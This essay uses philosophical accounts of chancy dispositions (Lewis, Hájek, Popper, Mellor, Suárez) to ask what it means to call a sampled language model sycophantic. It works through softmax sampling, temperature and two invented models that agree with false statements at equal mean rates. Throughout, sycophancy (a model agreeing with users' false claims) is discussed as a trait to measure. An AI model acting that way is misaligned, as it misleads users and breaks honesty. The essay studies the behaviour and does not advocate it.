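# Chancy dispositions in sampled language models: propensities, proportions and the threshold for a trait

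## Dispositions, prompts and sampling

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Fragility is the standard example. A fragile glass tends to break when struck. People now describe large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in similar terms. They call one model honest and another sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with users whether or not they are right.

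Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Even a sycophantic model will sometimes contradict a user who is wrong. Its sycophancy would then be a chancy disposition, which may fail to manifest even when its stimulus occurs and nothing interferes. A sure-fire disposition always manifests under those conditions.

Philosophers disagree about chancy dispositions. Some hold that a genuine disposition guarantees its manifestation. Others treat a chancy disposition as a propensity, a physical tendency that explains a probability. Still others explain dispositions by the proportion of cases in which a thing would behave a certain way, or treat them as possibilities that come in degrees. Philosophers developed these accounts mostly with glasses and atoms in mind, and it is not obvious which, if any, fits a chatbot.

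### The fragile glass

Striking the glass is the stimulus for its fragility, and breaking is the manifestation. The glass can be fragile even if it sits in a cupboard for a century and never breaks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object's actual behaviour is never necessary for it to have its dispositions.

A fragile glass has some property that would join with a striking to cause it to break. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), called this property the causal basis of the disposition. In a glass it is presumably some feature of the microscopic structure, and other fragile things may have other bases. Lewis required the basis to be intrinsic, so that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature always have the same dispositions. His example was Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very big brother who is neither.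 Anyone who picks on Willie will regret it, but the disposition responsible belongs to the brother. For a language model, the natural candidate for a basis is its weights, the billions of numbers that training fixes. It is less clear whether the basis also includes the part of the system that makes the random choices.

The obvious way to define a disposition is with an "if" sentence: a fragile thing is one that would break if struck. On the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed at a time to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus at that time. In *Dispositions and Powers*, Friend and Kimpton-Nye (2023) explain why the analysis needs "would" and can't use the plain "if" of elementary logic. A statement with the plain "if" counts as true whenever its first half is false, so an iron pot that never meets any stress would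 count as fragile, just as a porcelain vase does.

Lewis thought the simple analysis was false because of finks. A fink removes a disposition, or supplies a missing one, just when the stimulus arrives. For example, a sorcerer might watch over a fragile glass, ready to toughen it the instant anything struck it. A mask leaves the disposition in place but stops it from showing, as when bubble wrap keeps a fragile vase from breaking.

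In both of these cases something gets in the way, and without the sorcerer or the wrapping the object would break. Lewis could still accept the simple analysis as a rough generalisation, since fragile things do mostly break when something strikes them. A sampled language model raises a different difficulty. With nothing in the way, it may give the response on one occasion and withhold it on the next, and the response may be the rarer outcome of the two. (The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that real glasses are chancy as well.)

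The word "fragile" also doesn't specify a stimulus. Striking surely counts, but the Stanford Encyclopedia entry raises the question of whether twisting and shaking do too, and whether splintering is as good a manifestation as shattering. Philosophers therefore separate everyday disposition words from explicit descriptions such as "disposed to break when struck". "Sycophantic" is an everyday word, so anyone measuring sycophancy must first choose a kind of prompt and a kind of answer. In what follows, the stimulus is a prompt in which a user states something false, and the manifestation is an answer that agrees. Someone who instead chose prompts containing bad poems, and answers that praise them, could get different results from the same model.

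### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands or more. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, describes the score as a measure of fit between two lists of numbers, one summarising the text so far and the other representing the candidate token. Scores can be any size, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

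p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) ÷ Σ exp(z(u)/T)

Here z(v) is the score of token v, the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number chosen by whoever runs the model. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose a user falsely writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and suppose the model's reply can begin with one of only three tokens.

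| Opening token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| Well | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| Yes | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to all three would not change them. At T = 1, a gap of one point makes the higher-scoring token about 2.7 times as likely as the lower. Halving the temperature doubles the effective gap and raises the ratio to about 7.4. Lowering the temperature therefore concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and raising it brings the probabilities of all tokens closer to equal.

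The program then draws one token. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. The program adds the token whose piece the dart hits to the text, the model computes new scores for the longer text, and this repeats until the program draws a marker that ends the answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and sampling approaches the same behaviour as the temperature falls towards zero. Many systems also remove the least likely tokens before the draw. Without this step, every token has a probability above zero, even an absurd one.

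The chance of a whole answer is the product of the chances of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose that at T = 1 the model continues "Well" with "yes" with probability 0.2 and "no" with probability 0.8. Since the chance of "Well" is 0.245, the chance of an answer that begins "Well, yes" is 0.245 × 0.2, or 0.049 (ignoring the comma). These products shrink quickly as answers get longer. If every token in a 100-token answer had a probability of 0.9, the model would produce that exact answer about once in 38,000 attempts.

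Many different answers count as agreeing with the user, so the chance of agreement is the sum of the chances of all those answers. If answers that open with "Yes" always go on to agree, and answers that open with "No" never do, the chance of agreement in the example is 0.090 + 0.049, or about 0.139. This is the *chance at a prompt*, p(x), where x is the prompt about the Great Wall. In practice nobody can list all the agreeing answers, so researchers estimate p(x) by running the same prompt many times and counting the answers that agree.

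Temperature also changes this number. At T = 0.5 the second step sharpens too, so the probability of "yes" after "Well" drops from 0.2 to about 0.059. The chance of agreement falls to 0.016 + 0.117 × 0.059, or about 0.023. Under greedy decoding it is zero. The same weights and prompt therefore give a 14%, 2% or 0% chance of agreement depending on the decoding settings, and a claim about how often a model agrees is incomplete without them.

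Users cannot always choose the sampling settings. Developers must omit the temperature from requests to Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. AWS's reference page *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only temperature that users may set for that earlier model.

### The draw and the prompt

A behaviour can fail to appear because of chance in sampling or because of the choice of prompt. On the Great Wall prompt, the model had a 14% chance of agreeing, and in this sample it happened not to. But the model might also agree nearly always when the false statement concerns the user's own job and almost never when it concerns geography. A tester who asks only about geography would then see very little agreement, however often they repeat the question.

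Even with random sampling, the draw may make little difference at a given prompt. If the top token's score is ten points higher than the next, the second token is about 22,000 times less likely at T = 1. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) reports that models sometimes behave almost deterministically at temperatures above zero, and that many switch between this pattern and a more random one. A model's behavior can therefore range from nearly sure-fire to highly chancy depending on the prompt.

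There is a standard way to measure the two sources separately. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies it to tests of whether models answer questions correctly, and it works equally well for agreement. Score each answer 1 if it agrees and 0 if it does not. The variance of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread around their average, then splits exactly into two parts:

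total variance = variance of p(x) between prompts + average of p(x) × (1 − p(x)) over prompts

The first part comes from differences between prompts and the second from the draw. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that, at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, the draw usually contributed more than the choice of questions. On one coding test, the draw dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and the questions dominated at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. These results concern correctness, and the split could well differ for something like sycophancy.

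### Models A and B

A single average can hide a lot, as an example with two invented models shows. The example uses 1,000 equally weighted prompts, in each of which a user states something false. A rule that assigns weights to prompts is a *prompt distribution*, and equal weighting is the simplest one.

Model A agrees with a user's false statement with chance 0.9 on 100 of the 1,000 prompts and with chance 0.02 on the other 900. Model B does so with chance 0.108 on every prompt. A model's *mean rate* is the average of its chances across all the prompts, weighted by the prompt distribution. A's mean rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.108, the same as B's.

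| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rate | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Variance between prompts | 0.0697 | 0 |
| Variance from the draw | 0.0266 | 0.0963 |
| Total variance | 0.0963 | 0.0963 |

The total variances have to match, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends only on its mean rate. Nearly three quarters of A's variance comes from differences between prompts, and all of B's comes from random sampling.

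A tester who puts each prompt to each model once would expect about 108 agreements from either model, and could not tell the two apart from the counts alone. Putting each prompt to them ten times would separate them. A would agree about nine times out of ten on each of its 100 bad prompts, and never on about 735 of the others. B would agree at least once on about 680 of the 1,000 prompts, usually only once or twice, and five or more times on only two or three.

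On any of the 100 bad prompts, A will almost certainly tell the user they are right, and asking again will not help much, while B will agree about one time in nine. On the other 900 prompts, B agrees more than five times as often as A. A could be called sycophantic because of the 100 prompts, or honest with an exception for those prompts. B could be said to have a mild but general sycophancy, or no such trait at all, since it contradicts the user 89% of the time on every prompt. The mean rate is the same for both models, so the choice between these descriptions depends on what a disposition is.

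## The view that a disposition guarantees its manifestation

On the strictest view, every genuine disposition is sure-fire. A model disposed to agree with false statements would agree with all of them, and contradicting even one would show that it lacked the disposition. By this standard hardly any chatbot is sycophantic. The view still has attractions, even if that result may seem reason enough to drop it.

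Philosophers usually state this view as the simple conditional analysis, on which a fragile glass is one that would break if struck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed it. The analysis replaces an obscure property, one that may never show itself, with an everyday "would" sentence. It also makes dispositions easy to test. Rudolf Carnap had earlier proposed the rule that if something is put into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves, so one trial settles the question. The simple conditional analysis also covers sugar that stays dry, which Carnap's rule doesn't.

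The view also suits many engineered things. If a fuse blew on only nine out of ten dangerous currents, an electrician would call it faulty and look for the defect, rather than say it had a fairly strong disposition to blow. The same goes for most software, such as a calculator, which we would call broken if it sometimes got 7 × 8 wrong.

Sungho Choi is one of the view's recent defenders. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, quotes Choi as counting the guarantee among the advantages of the simple analysis. On that analysis, if a glass is disposed to break when struck, and something strikes it, it follows logically that the glass breaks. The view has some appeal, because if a glass could survive any number of blows and still be disposed to break, it would be hard to say what the claim about its disposition rules out.

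Masks seem to be counterexamples to Choi's view, since a fragile glass in bubble wrap survives the blow. Choi replies that the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck *without the wrapping*, but not disposed to break when struck, and that "fragile" in everyday speech carries some such condition about normal circumstances. Likewise, a chatbot behind a filter that blocks flattering answers would not be disposed to flatter users, only to flatter them without the filter. This reply conflicts with David Lewis's view that exact duplicates have the same dispositions, because a wrapped glass and an unwrapped duplicate now differ. Critics also worry that "normal circumstances" will turn out to mean "circumstances in which the glass breaks", which would make the analysis empty.

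### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis wanted to keep basing the analysis on a "would" sentence while allowing for finks. The definition in *Finkish Dispositions* concerns a thing x, a time t, a stimulus s and a response r. Roughly, x has the disposition at t to respond to s with r just in case it has, at that time, some intrinsic property B that meets the following condition. If s happened to x at t, and x kept B until some later time t′, then s and B would together cause r, and would be a complete cause of r as far as x's own properties go.

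Lewis added the clauses one at a time, to deal with particular cases:

- **x keeps B until t′.** The sorcerer's glass would lose its fragile structure if something struck it. Supposing that it keeps the structure gives the right answer, that it would break. The time t′ is however long the process takes, since cracks need time to spread.
- **s and B cause r.** Imagine a tough glass that a sorcerer would weaken as soon as anything struck it. It would break, and it would keep its colour throughout. Without a clause about causes, its colour could serve as B, and the tough glass would count as fragile.
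- **The cause is complete as far as x's properties go.** Suppose that breaking requires two properties, and the glass has only one but would gain the other on being struck. The property it already has would be part of the cause. Lewis thought the unstruck glass was not fragile, so part of the cause cannot be enough.

For a language model, B in Lewis's definition can be the weights. If a chat service switched to a blunter model whenever a user said something false, the switch would act as a fink. Under Lewis's definition, whether the original model had the disposition would depend on what its weights would have done had they stayed in place. For a sampled model, there may be no single thing they would have done.

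### Hájek's two glasses

Hájek thinks the sorcerers were unnecessary, because ordinary glasses already refute the simple analysis. Their dispositions are *minkish* (the "mi" is for "might"), in that a glass disposed to break when struck might not break when it is struck. This can happen in two ways.

The response may be chancy. A glass that has a 90% chance of breaking if someone strikes it is certainly fragile. But it might survive, and Hájek holds that this is incompatible with the claim that it *would* break if struck. Even if he is wrong, that claim is false when someone strikes the glass and it survives, since its first half is true and its second half false. The glass was still fragile, which is why it was lucky to survive.

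Or the stimulus may be unspecific. A glass might have a strong spot, covering perhaps a tenth of its surface, that can withstand a blow. The glass is still fragile, but it is false that it would break if someone struck it, because the blow might land on the strong spot.

The two problems are distinct. If a glass has the same 90% chance of breaking wherever it is struck, the location of the blow doesn't explain why it survived. If another glass is almost certain to survive a blow to its strong spot and almost certain to break when struck anywhere else, chance explains very little. Models A and B differ in much the same way. B is equally chancy on every prompt, while A, with its 100 bad prompts, is like a tough glass with a weak spot. A is also slightly chancy, and Hájek allows for combinations of the two problems, such as a glass whose one strong spot only sometimes saves it.

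A natural repair is to say that a fragile glass would *probably* break if someone struck it. This handles the glass with a uniform 90% chance, but not the glass with the strong spot, because a blow there would probably leave it intact. The result is also awkward for Model A. On Hájek's reasoning, it is false that A would probably agree with a user's false statement, and also false that A would probably contradict it, because the statement might be one of the 100. Averaging over all the prompts would require a rule for weighting them, which the word "probably" does not supply. Hájek also worries that the repair is circular, because the probability is presumably an objective chance, and many philosophers explain objective chances as dispositions that come in degrees.

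Lewis's definition does no better. Suppose that A receives one of its 100 bad prompts and contradicts the user, despite a 90% probability of agreeing. One event causes another only if both happen, so nothing caused A to agree. The prompt and the weights were therefore not a complete cause of agreement, and by Lewis's definition A was not disposed to agree on that occasion. A follower of Lewis could say that the response was really a 90% probability of agreement, which the model displays every time, but that amounts to adopting the propensity view.

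Hájek points out that Lewis was in a bad position to resist. Lewis believed the world is full of objective chances, treated "it would" and "it might not" as incompatible, and once wrote that certain "would" sentences about a chancy world are "flatly, determinately false".

Choi can consistently reply that the lucky glass was never disposed to break. Hájek responds with glasses that are harder to dismiss, including one that shatters wherever it is struck except at a single point. By Choi's standard, even this glass is not disposed to break when struck. Perhaps no real glass is, since its molecular bonds are subject to quantum chance. For sampled language models, the problem arises without any appeal to physics. Unless the system discards unlikely tokens, no prompt guarantees any particular kind of answer. By Choi's standard, Model A would then not be disposed to agree or to contradict on any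 prompt.

### Whether "would" survives chance

Some philosophers reject the step from "it might not" to "it is false that it would". Robert Stalnaker defended conditional excluded middle, the principle that for any supposition, a given result either would follow or would not. On this principle, there is a fact about whether the 90% glass would break if someone struck it now, even though nobody can find it out. Hájek then can't call the conditional false just because the outcome is chancy. But the principle doesn't help if someone strikes the glass and it survives, because the conditional is then false on Stalnaker's theory too.

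This view also makes dispositions strangely short-lived. Suppose B would agree with a prompt sent at noon but contradict the same prompt sent a minute later. B would then have a disposition at noon that it lacked at 12:01, although its weights had not changed. Two exact copies of B could differ in the same way. This is far from what people mean when they call a model sycophantic.

Testing by one trial runs into a related problem, with or without Stalnaker's principle. In an example from *Chances, Counterfactuals, and Similarity* (Williams 2007), someone tosses two dice and they happen to land on a pair of ones. On the usual theories, it is then true that if someone tossed the dice, they would land on a pair of ones, although the chance was only 1 in 36. By the same logic, one agreement from B is enough to show that B was disposed to agree at that moment. A single trial is a good test of a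 fuse, but with a sampled model the result mostly reflects which output happened to be drawn.

Another defence starts from how many ordinary claims would be false if Hájek were right. John Hawthorne argued in 2005 that quantum mechanics threatens nearly every ordinary "would" sentence. If I had dropped a plate, there would have been a tiny chance of its flying off sideways. So it might have flown off sideways, and it seems to follow that "it would have fallen to the floor" is false. Most people will think this reasoning has gone wrong somewhere. If it has, whatever makes the sentence about the plate true might also make it true that a fragile glass would break.

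Lewis's solution was based on comparing possible situations. "If A happened, B would happen" is true if B happens in all the closest situations in which A happens. Lewis proposed that remarkable coincidences, such as a plate flying sideways, make a situation less close. Hawthorne replied with a case in which a huge number of people each flip a coin a million times. It would be remarkable for any given coin to land heads every time, so Lewis's proposal implies that each coin would not, and therefore that none would. But with enough coins, at least one probably would.

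Williams accepts this objection and replaces "remarkable" with "atypical". A situation is typical if its overall pattern of events fits the chances, as when a long run of fair coin flips contains about as many heads as tails. Situations in which plates fly sideways are atypical, so the sentence about the plate is true on this account.

This defence works for outcomes that are nearly certain. Hawthorne also imagined a monkey whose brain happens to give it a 20% chance of producing a readable dissertation if it started typing. Neither Hawthorne nor Williams wants to say that the monkey *would* type junk. A 20% outcome is not atypical, and neither is a glass surviving when it had a 10% chance of doing so, or Model B agreeing. Even with a 2% chance of agreeing on each of its 900 ordinary prompts, A should agree about 18 times, and a run with no agreements would itself be atypical. So the defence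 probably covers prompts on which one answer is overwhelmingly likely, but makes little difference to A and B.

Stipulating that a high enough chance makes "would" true does not work, as Kocurek explains in *Does Chance Undermine Would?*. Suppose the required chance is 0.999, and a biased coin lands heads with chance 0.9999. Then each flip in a series of a billion would land heads. It follows that all of them would, yet the chance of a billion heads in a row is almost nil. The same problem arises for A if the required chance is 0.9. A would agree on each of its 100 bad prompts, and so on all of them, but the chance of that is only about 1 in 38,000.

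Kocurek holds that chancy "would" sentences are unsettled, like claims about the future. Nothing yet settles whether tomorrow's coin flip will land heads, but that doesn't make it false that it will. This seems the most promising way to avoid making most everyday "would" sentences false, but it is less useful for defending the simple analysis. As Hájek notes, it is *true* that the glass is fragile, so its fragility cannot consist in an unsettled conditional. Kocurek also sets aside the problem of unspecific stimuli, so the glass with the strong spot remains a counterexample.

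### Models A and B under greedy decoding

A defender of the guarantee can also remove the chance from the machine. Under greedy decoding, the model answers a given prompt the same way every time. Assume that one token settles whether an answer agrees, that there is just one token for agreeing and one for contradicting, and that the chances given for A and B hold at a temperature of 1. (The assumption matters. If "Yes" and "Right" each had a probability of 0.3 and "No" had 0.4, greedy decoding would choose "No", although a sampled answer would agree 60% of the time.)

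A then always agrees on its 100 bad prompts, where the agreeing token is the likelier one, and never agrees on the other 900. B contradicts the user on all 1,000.

| Decoding | Model A agrees | Model B agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at T = 1 | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Sampling at T = 0.5 | 9.9% | 1.4% |
| Greedy | 10%, always the same 100 prompts | 0% |

The strict view works well for A here. A is disposed to agree on each of 100 exact prompts and to contradict on each of the others, and one trial per prompt is enough to tell them apart. The strict view also partly fits some sampled systems. If a system discards every token with a probability below 5% before the draw, A is certain to contradict the user on its 900 ordinary prompts, but its bad prompts and all of B's prompts remain chancy.

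Whether A is disposed to agree with false statements *in general* is harder to say, even without any randomness in the system. Vetter's *Multi-track dispositions* (2013) describes the same difficulty for fragility. If the stimulus is narrow, such as a blow from a hammer, then a vase that breaks when dropped does not manifest its fragility. If the stimulus covers everything that ever breaks a fragile thing, including changes of temperature and a soprano's singing, then the conditional is false, because the vase may well survive a change of temperature. For A, narrow stimuli give 100 separate dispositions and no account of what unites them. The broad stimulus, a user stating something false, gives no disposition to agree, because A contradicts most false statements.

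Greedy decoding also turns small differences in probability into absolute differences in behavior. Under the same assumption, a model with a 0.51 chance of agreeing on a prompt would always agree, while one with a 0.49 chance never would. B would have the same record as a model with a one-in-a-million chance of agreeing on every prompt. If a company tested B with greedy decoding and then released it at a temperature of 1, it would see no agreement in testing, but users would get about 108 agreements for every 1,000 false statements they made.

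## The view that a model's tendencies are propensities

On the propensity view, chance is part of the disposition. Model B has a 0.108 chance of agreeing with any given false statement, so it has a weak tendency to agree. This tendency explains why it agrees in about one answer in nine, and the other eight answers are not evidence against it. A company that wants to know what its users will encounter needs a description of the model that includes this chance.

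The philosopher of science Karl Popper developed this view in the 1950s, mainly with physics in mind, after giving up the idea that probabilities are frequencies. On this view, an experimental arrangement has a tendency of a certain strength to produce each of its possible outcomes, and the probability of an outcome is the strength of the tendency to produce it (Rosenthal 2006, *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*).

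Frequency theories of probability have trouble with events that happen only once. On the simplest such theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out, a coin tossed exactly once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, and a coin never tossed has none. Many prompts, such as a user's long personal message, are also sent and answered only once. A propensity theorist can still hold that the model had a 14% chance of agreeing with the user, whichever answer it gave.

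Popper (1996), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, writes a claim of this kind as p(a,b) = r, where a is a result and b the conditions that produce it. In the Great Wall example, a is agreement, r is about 0.139, and b includes the weights, the exact prompt and the temperature. Repeated trials can test the claim, which is a hypothesis like any other in physics. If a die lands on six too often, investigators may X-ray it, find a piece of lead, and replace "this die is homogeneous" with "this die is loaded". Likewise, a tester who expects 14% agreement and finds 30% might suspect that the provider has changed the model or added hidden instructions to the prompt.

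### Outcomes or distributions

The obvious candidate for the manifestation of a propensity is the outcome. If so, the model has a graded disposition to agree, of strength 0.139. This disposition manifests when the model agrees and fails to manifest when it doesn't, even though nothing interferes.

Mellor (1971), in *The Matter of Chance*, instead held that chances themselves manifest propensities, such as a coin's bias. As Glynn (2011) explains in *Review of D. H. Mellor, The Matter of Chance*, Mellor thought that a disposition always shows in the right circumstances, so a glass that survives a suitable drop is not fragile at that time. The results of coin flips vary, so they can't be the manifestation of the coin's bias. But every flip of the same coin by the same device has the same chances of heads, tails and landing on edge, so Mellor took that chance distribution to be the manifestation.

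On Mellor's version, a language model at fixed settings has a sure-fire disposition. Each time it receives the Great Wall prompt at a temperature of 1, it displays a 14% chance of agreement, tiny rounding differences aside. Even Choi could accept such a disposition. In one way the idea suits language models better than coins, because nobody can look at a coin's distribution, but software can print the next-token probabilities that a model computes before each draw. However, the program never computes the distribution over whole answers, which is the one that matters for agreement.

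Mellor's version gives an odd result for the invented pair when the stimulus is as broad as "a user states something false". B displays a 0.108 chance of agreeing whatever the statement is, so it has a general propensity to agree. Although A is the model that reliably gives in on 100 topics, the chance it displays varies from prompt to prompt, so by Mellor's standard it has a separate propensity for each prompt but none for the broad stimulus.

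If we added a tester who picks prompts at random, there would be a single number again, because the tester and A together always display a chance of 0.108. Popper could accept this, because he ascribed propensities to whole arrangements. But Mellor ascribed them to lasting things, such as coins, and the tester's way of picking prompts is not a property of A.

Several critics, including Vetter, object to the idea of dispositions to have a chance. Glynn objects that Mellor gives no good reason for the rule that dispositions never fail to show. Every disposition produces a chance distribution, even if it is a trivial one. A good fuse, for example, has a chance of 1 of blowing when the current is too high. If so, a coin's bias is related to its 50% chance of heads in the way the fuse's disposition is related to its chance of blowing, not to the blowing itself. Mellor's argument that dispositions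 explain events doesn't show that they explain chances.

Glynn also suspects that propensities are superfluous. Mellor argued that a symmetrical coin must have a 50% chance of heads. His argument relies on a principle he called connectivity, that two physical systems cannot differ in only one property. If we chalk a T on the heads side and an H on the tails side, and the two sides are alike in everything connected with bias, then the side now marked H must have the same chance of landing up as the heads side had before. That is the tails side, so heads and tails have equal chances. Glynn replies that the argument works just as well if the chances depend directly on the coin's physical properties, with no propensity in between.

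That objection has some force for language models. At a given temperature, the weights and the prompt already fix the probabilities, so there is nothing left for a propensity to explain. A defender could say that "propensity" describes what the weights do at a more useful level, much as "bias" summarises the facts about a coin that matter for tossing it. Whether a given model has anything so unified is an empirical question. B might, but A looks more like a list of separate numbers.

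### One answer and many

Rosenthal finds two views of a propensity's manifestation in Popper's writings. On the single-case view, it is the outcome of one trial. On the long-run view, it is the approximate frequency with which an outcome would occur over many repetitions of the experiment.

Suppose a tester sends the Great Wall prompt 100 times, each in a fresh conversation, and gets 17 answers that agree. On the single-case view, the disposition was present in all 100 runs and manifested in 17, and that count is evidence of the disposition's strength. With a 0.139 chance of agreement on each run, the tester should expect about 14 agreements, and any count from 7 to 21 would be unremarkable.

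On the long-run view, the tester has seen one manifestation of the propensity, a frequency of 17% over a rather short run, and no individual answer is a manifestation. This is awkward if the concern is what happens to users, because someone who asks once and gets a flattering answer is affected by that one answer. In *Single-case probabilities* (1991), the philosopher David Miller defends Popper's theory as the only objective account that makes proper sense of both single cases and the long run.

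Either way, the repetitions have to be genuine. Popper illustrates this with a game he calls Red or Blue. A gambler bets a shilling on each toss of a fair coin, on credit. The colour is Red whenever he owes the bank money and Blue whenever he does not. Each colour has a chance of about one half, but if he bets every second for a year, one colour will probably take up more than five sixths of the year. Each observation depends heavily on the one before, so checking the colour a second later does not repeat the experiment. To repeat it, the gambler would have to start a new game.

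Asking a chatbot the same question 100 times in one conversation has the same flaw. The model's earlier answers are part of the text it works from, and a model that has agreed once may be more likely to agree again. Starting a fresh conversation each time avoids this, and a tester can do so as often as the budget allows, even with the strangest prompt. This makes language models unusually good subjects for the theory. By contrast, Popper noted that a life insurer could learn enough about each applicant to put them in a class of one, where statistics are useless.

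### The circularity objection

Popper wanted propensities to tell us what probability is. Rosenthal argues that they can't, because every attempt to explain them brings probability back in.

Repeated runs of the Great Wall prompt would very probably produce about 14% agreement, but they might not. There is a chance of about one in three million that 100 runs would produce no agreement at all, just as a fair die can land on six every time, however often someone throws it. More runs make such a result rarer but never rule it out. The long-run view therefore relies on probability, which it was meant to explain. The single-case view has the same problem more directly, since on that view the disposition to agree manifests only with a certain probability. Popper also compared propensities to forces and to possibilities with different weights, but in this setting a stronger force or a weightier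 possibility is just one that prevails more often or with higher probability.

Anyone trying to analyse dispositions faces the reverse problem, as in Hájek's worry about the word "probably". If sycophancy is a high enough chance of agreeing, that chance can't in turn be explained as the strength of the model's tendency to agree.

One reply is to treat propensities as basic rather than define them. Rosenthal allows this, but thinks it leaves too much unexplained, including why propensities should obey the rules of probability and why they should have anything to do with frequencies.

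Mellor and David Lewis instead started from degrees of belief. Lewis's *Principal Principle*, in the simplified form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, is

C(A | ch(A) = x) = x

Here C is a reasonable person's degree of belief before any evidence, and ch(A) is the objective chance of A. Someone who knows that the chance of agreement is 0.139, and has no inside information about the draw, should expect agreement to degree 0.139. Chance is then whatever in the world ought to guide belief in this way. Rosenthal finds this more promising, but objects that it remains obscure how anything in nature could determine what we ought to believe.

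The most useful reply here seems to be to stop defining probability in terms of propensities but still use propensities to explain chances. In *The Chances of Propensities*, Suárez (2018) separates three things that Popper's followers tended to treat as one: the propensity, the chance of an outcome in a single case, and the frequency of that outcome in a series of trials. The propensity explains the chance, and frequencies test claims about it. Suárez takes no position on what probability ultimately is, so the account avoids the circularity. It is also compatible with both Mellor's version, where propensities fix chances with certainty, and the version where they produce outcomes with some probability.

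Rosenthal similarly concedes that anyone may use "propensity" for a disposition that is only probabilistically connected to its manifestations, as long as they don't then use propensities to interpret probability. Popper wanted propensities to provide that interpretation, but someone who asks whether a chatbot is sycophantic doesn't need one. They can take the probabilities from the softmax and leave open whether a draw from a pseudo-random number generator is really chancy.

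### Humphreys' paradox

The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a different problem in 1985. If an answer has a probability given a prompt, then the prompt normally also has a probability given the answer, but tendencies do not seem to be reversible in this way.

Suppose a tester picks one of the 1,000 prompts at random and sends it to Model A, and A agrees. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the prompt was one of the 100 bad ones:

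P(bad prompt | agreement) = (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ 0.108 ≈ 0.83

This reasoning is sound, and a colleague who saw only the answer should infer that the prompt was probably bad. But 0.83 is not the strength of any tendency in A, because A produces answers from prompts, not the other way around.

The mismatch leads to a contradiction. The tester chose the prompt before A answered, so the answer could not influence the choice. The propensity for a bad prompt should therefore be 0.1 whether A then agrees or contradicts. But Bayes' theorem gives 0.83 if A agrees and 0.011 if it contradicts. So three assumptions cannot all be true: that conditional probabilities of this kind are propensities, that later events do not change earlier propensities, and that propensities obey the standard rules of probability. Humphreys made this argument using photons that leave a source, meet a half-silvered mirror and may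 then reach a screen.

A language model can also assign probabilities to the tokens of the prompt, so one could calculate how likely a text was to begin with a certain question, given how it ended. But that calculation concerns texts the model writes from the beginning, and in a chat the user supplies the question. One could also show the model an answer and ask it to guess the question. It would have some tendency to guess one thing or another, but the answer would now be part of a new prompt, and the guesses might not match the probabilities calculated with Bayes' theorem.

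Some philosophers have responded by looking for alternatives to the standard rules of probability. According to Suárez, the only respectable one so far, Alfréd Rényi's, runs into similar objections. Hájek (2023) reports in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* that Donald Gillies denies that the paradox forces propensities to break the standard rules.

Suárez keeps the standard rules of probability but writes the chance of outcome b that propensity a grounds as Pₐ(b), rather than as the conditional probability P(b | a). The subscript shows which chance function is in use. That function assigns probabilities only to outcomes, not to a, so there is no inverse probability of a given b. In his example, a fair coin landing heads triggers the release of radioactive material. The coin's fairness fixes the chance of heads, and heads fixes the chance of decay in the environment, but heads does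 not fix any chance that the coin was fair.

For Model A and one of its bad prompts, the index would contain the weights, the settings and the prompt, and the chance of agreement would be 0.9. The tester and the model together form a larger arrangement, with its own index and chances for both prompts and answers. The figure of 0.83 describes this larger arrangement, so we don't have to credit A with a tendency to produce prompts.

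Distinguishing propensities from probabilities also lets propensities explain probabilities. Suárez treats it as a truism that nothing can explain itself, so a propensity that was identical to a 14% chance could not explain that chance. The distinction also allows different propensities to ground chances with the same value. With randomly chosen prompts, A and B both have a 0.108 chance of agreeing, but on Suárez's account different propensities ground those chances.

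Propensities can also combine or form a sequence. In one of Suárez's examples, a stronger gravitational field makes a loaded coin even more likely to land heads. An instruction never to contradict the user could similarly strengthen a model's tendency to agree. In another example, a machine has a propensity to produce fair coins, each with its own propensity to land heads. Sampling resembles this machine because each token the program draws changes the chances for the next.

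The index does not explain what a propensity is, however. Suárez says that propensities *ground* chances, meaning that they explain the chances without causing them. A war, for example, consists in what various people do and is not a further event that their actions cause. Similarly, a coin toss's 50% chance of heads consists in the coin's being fair. This is in slight tension with the platitude about explanation, because a chance that consists only in having a propensity is close to being identical with it. Suárez calls the account deflationary. It shows where an explanation of the chances belongs, but finding that explanation for a language model would require studying its weights.

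### Degrees of belief as propensities

Some philosophers have used similar ideas to explain belief. A *credence* is the strength of a belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Frank Ramsey loosely described it as the extent to which we are prepared to act on the belief. Icard's *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* replaces this tendency to act with a tendency inside the brain. According to the Sampling Hypothesis, the brain contains a generative model, a mechanism that produces possible situations. A person's credence in an event is roughly the proportion of times we would expect this mechanism to produce it.

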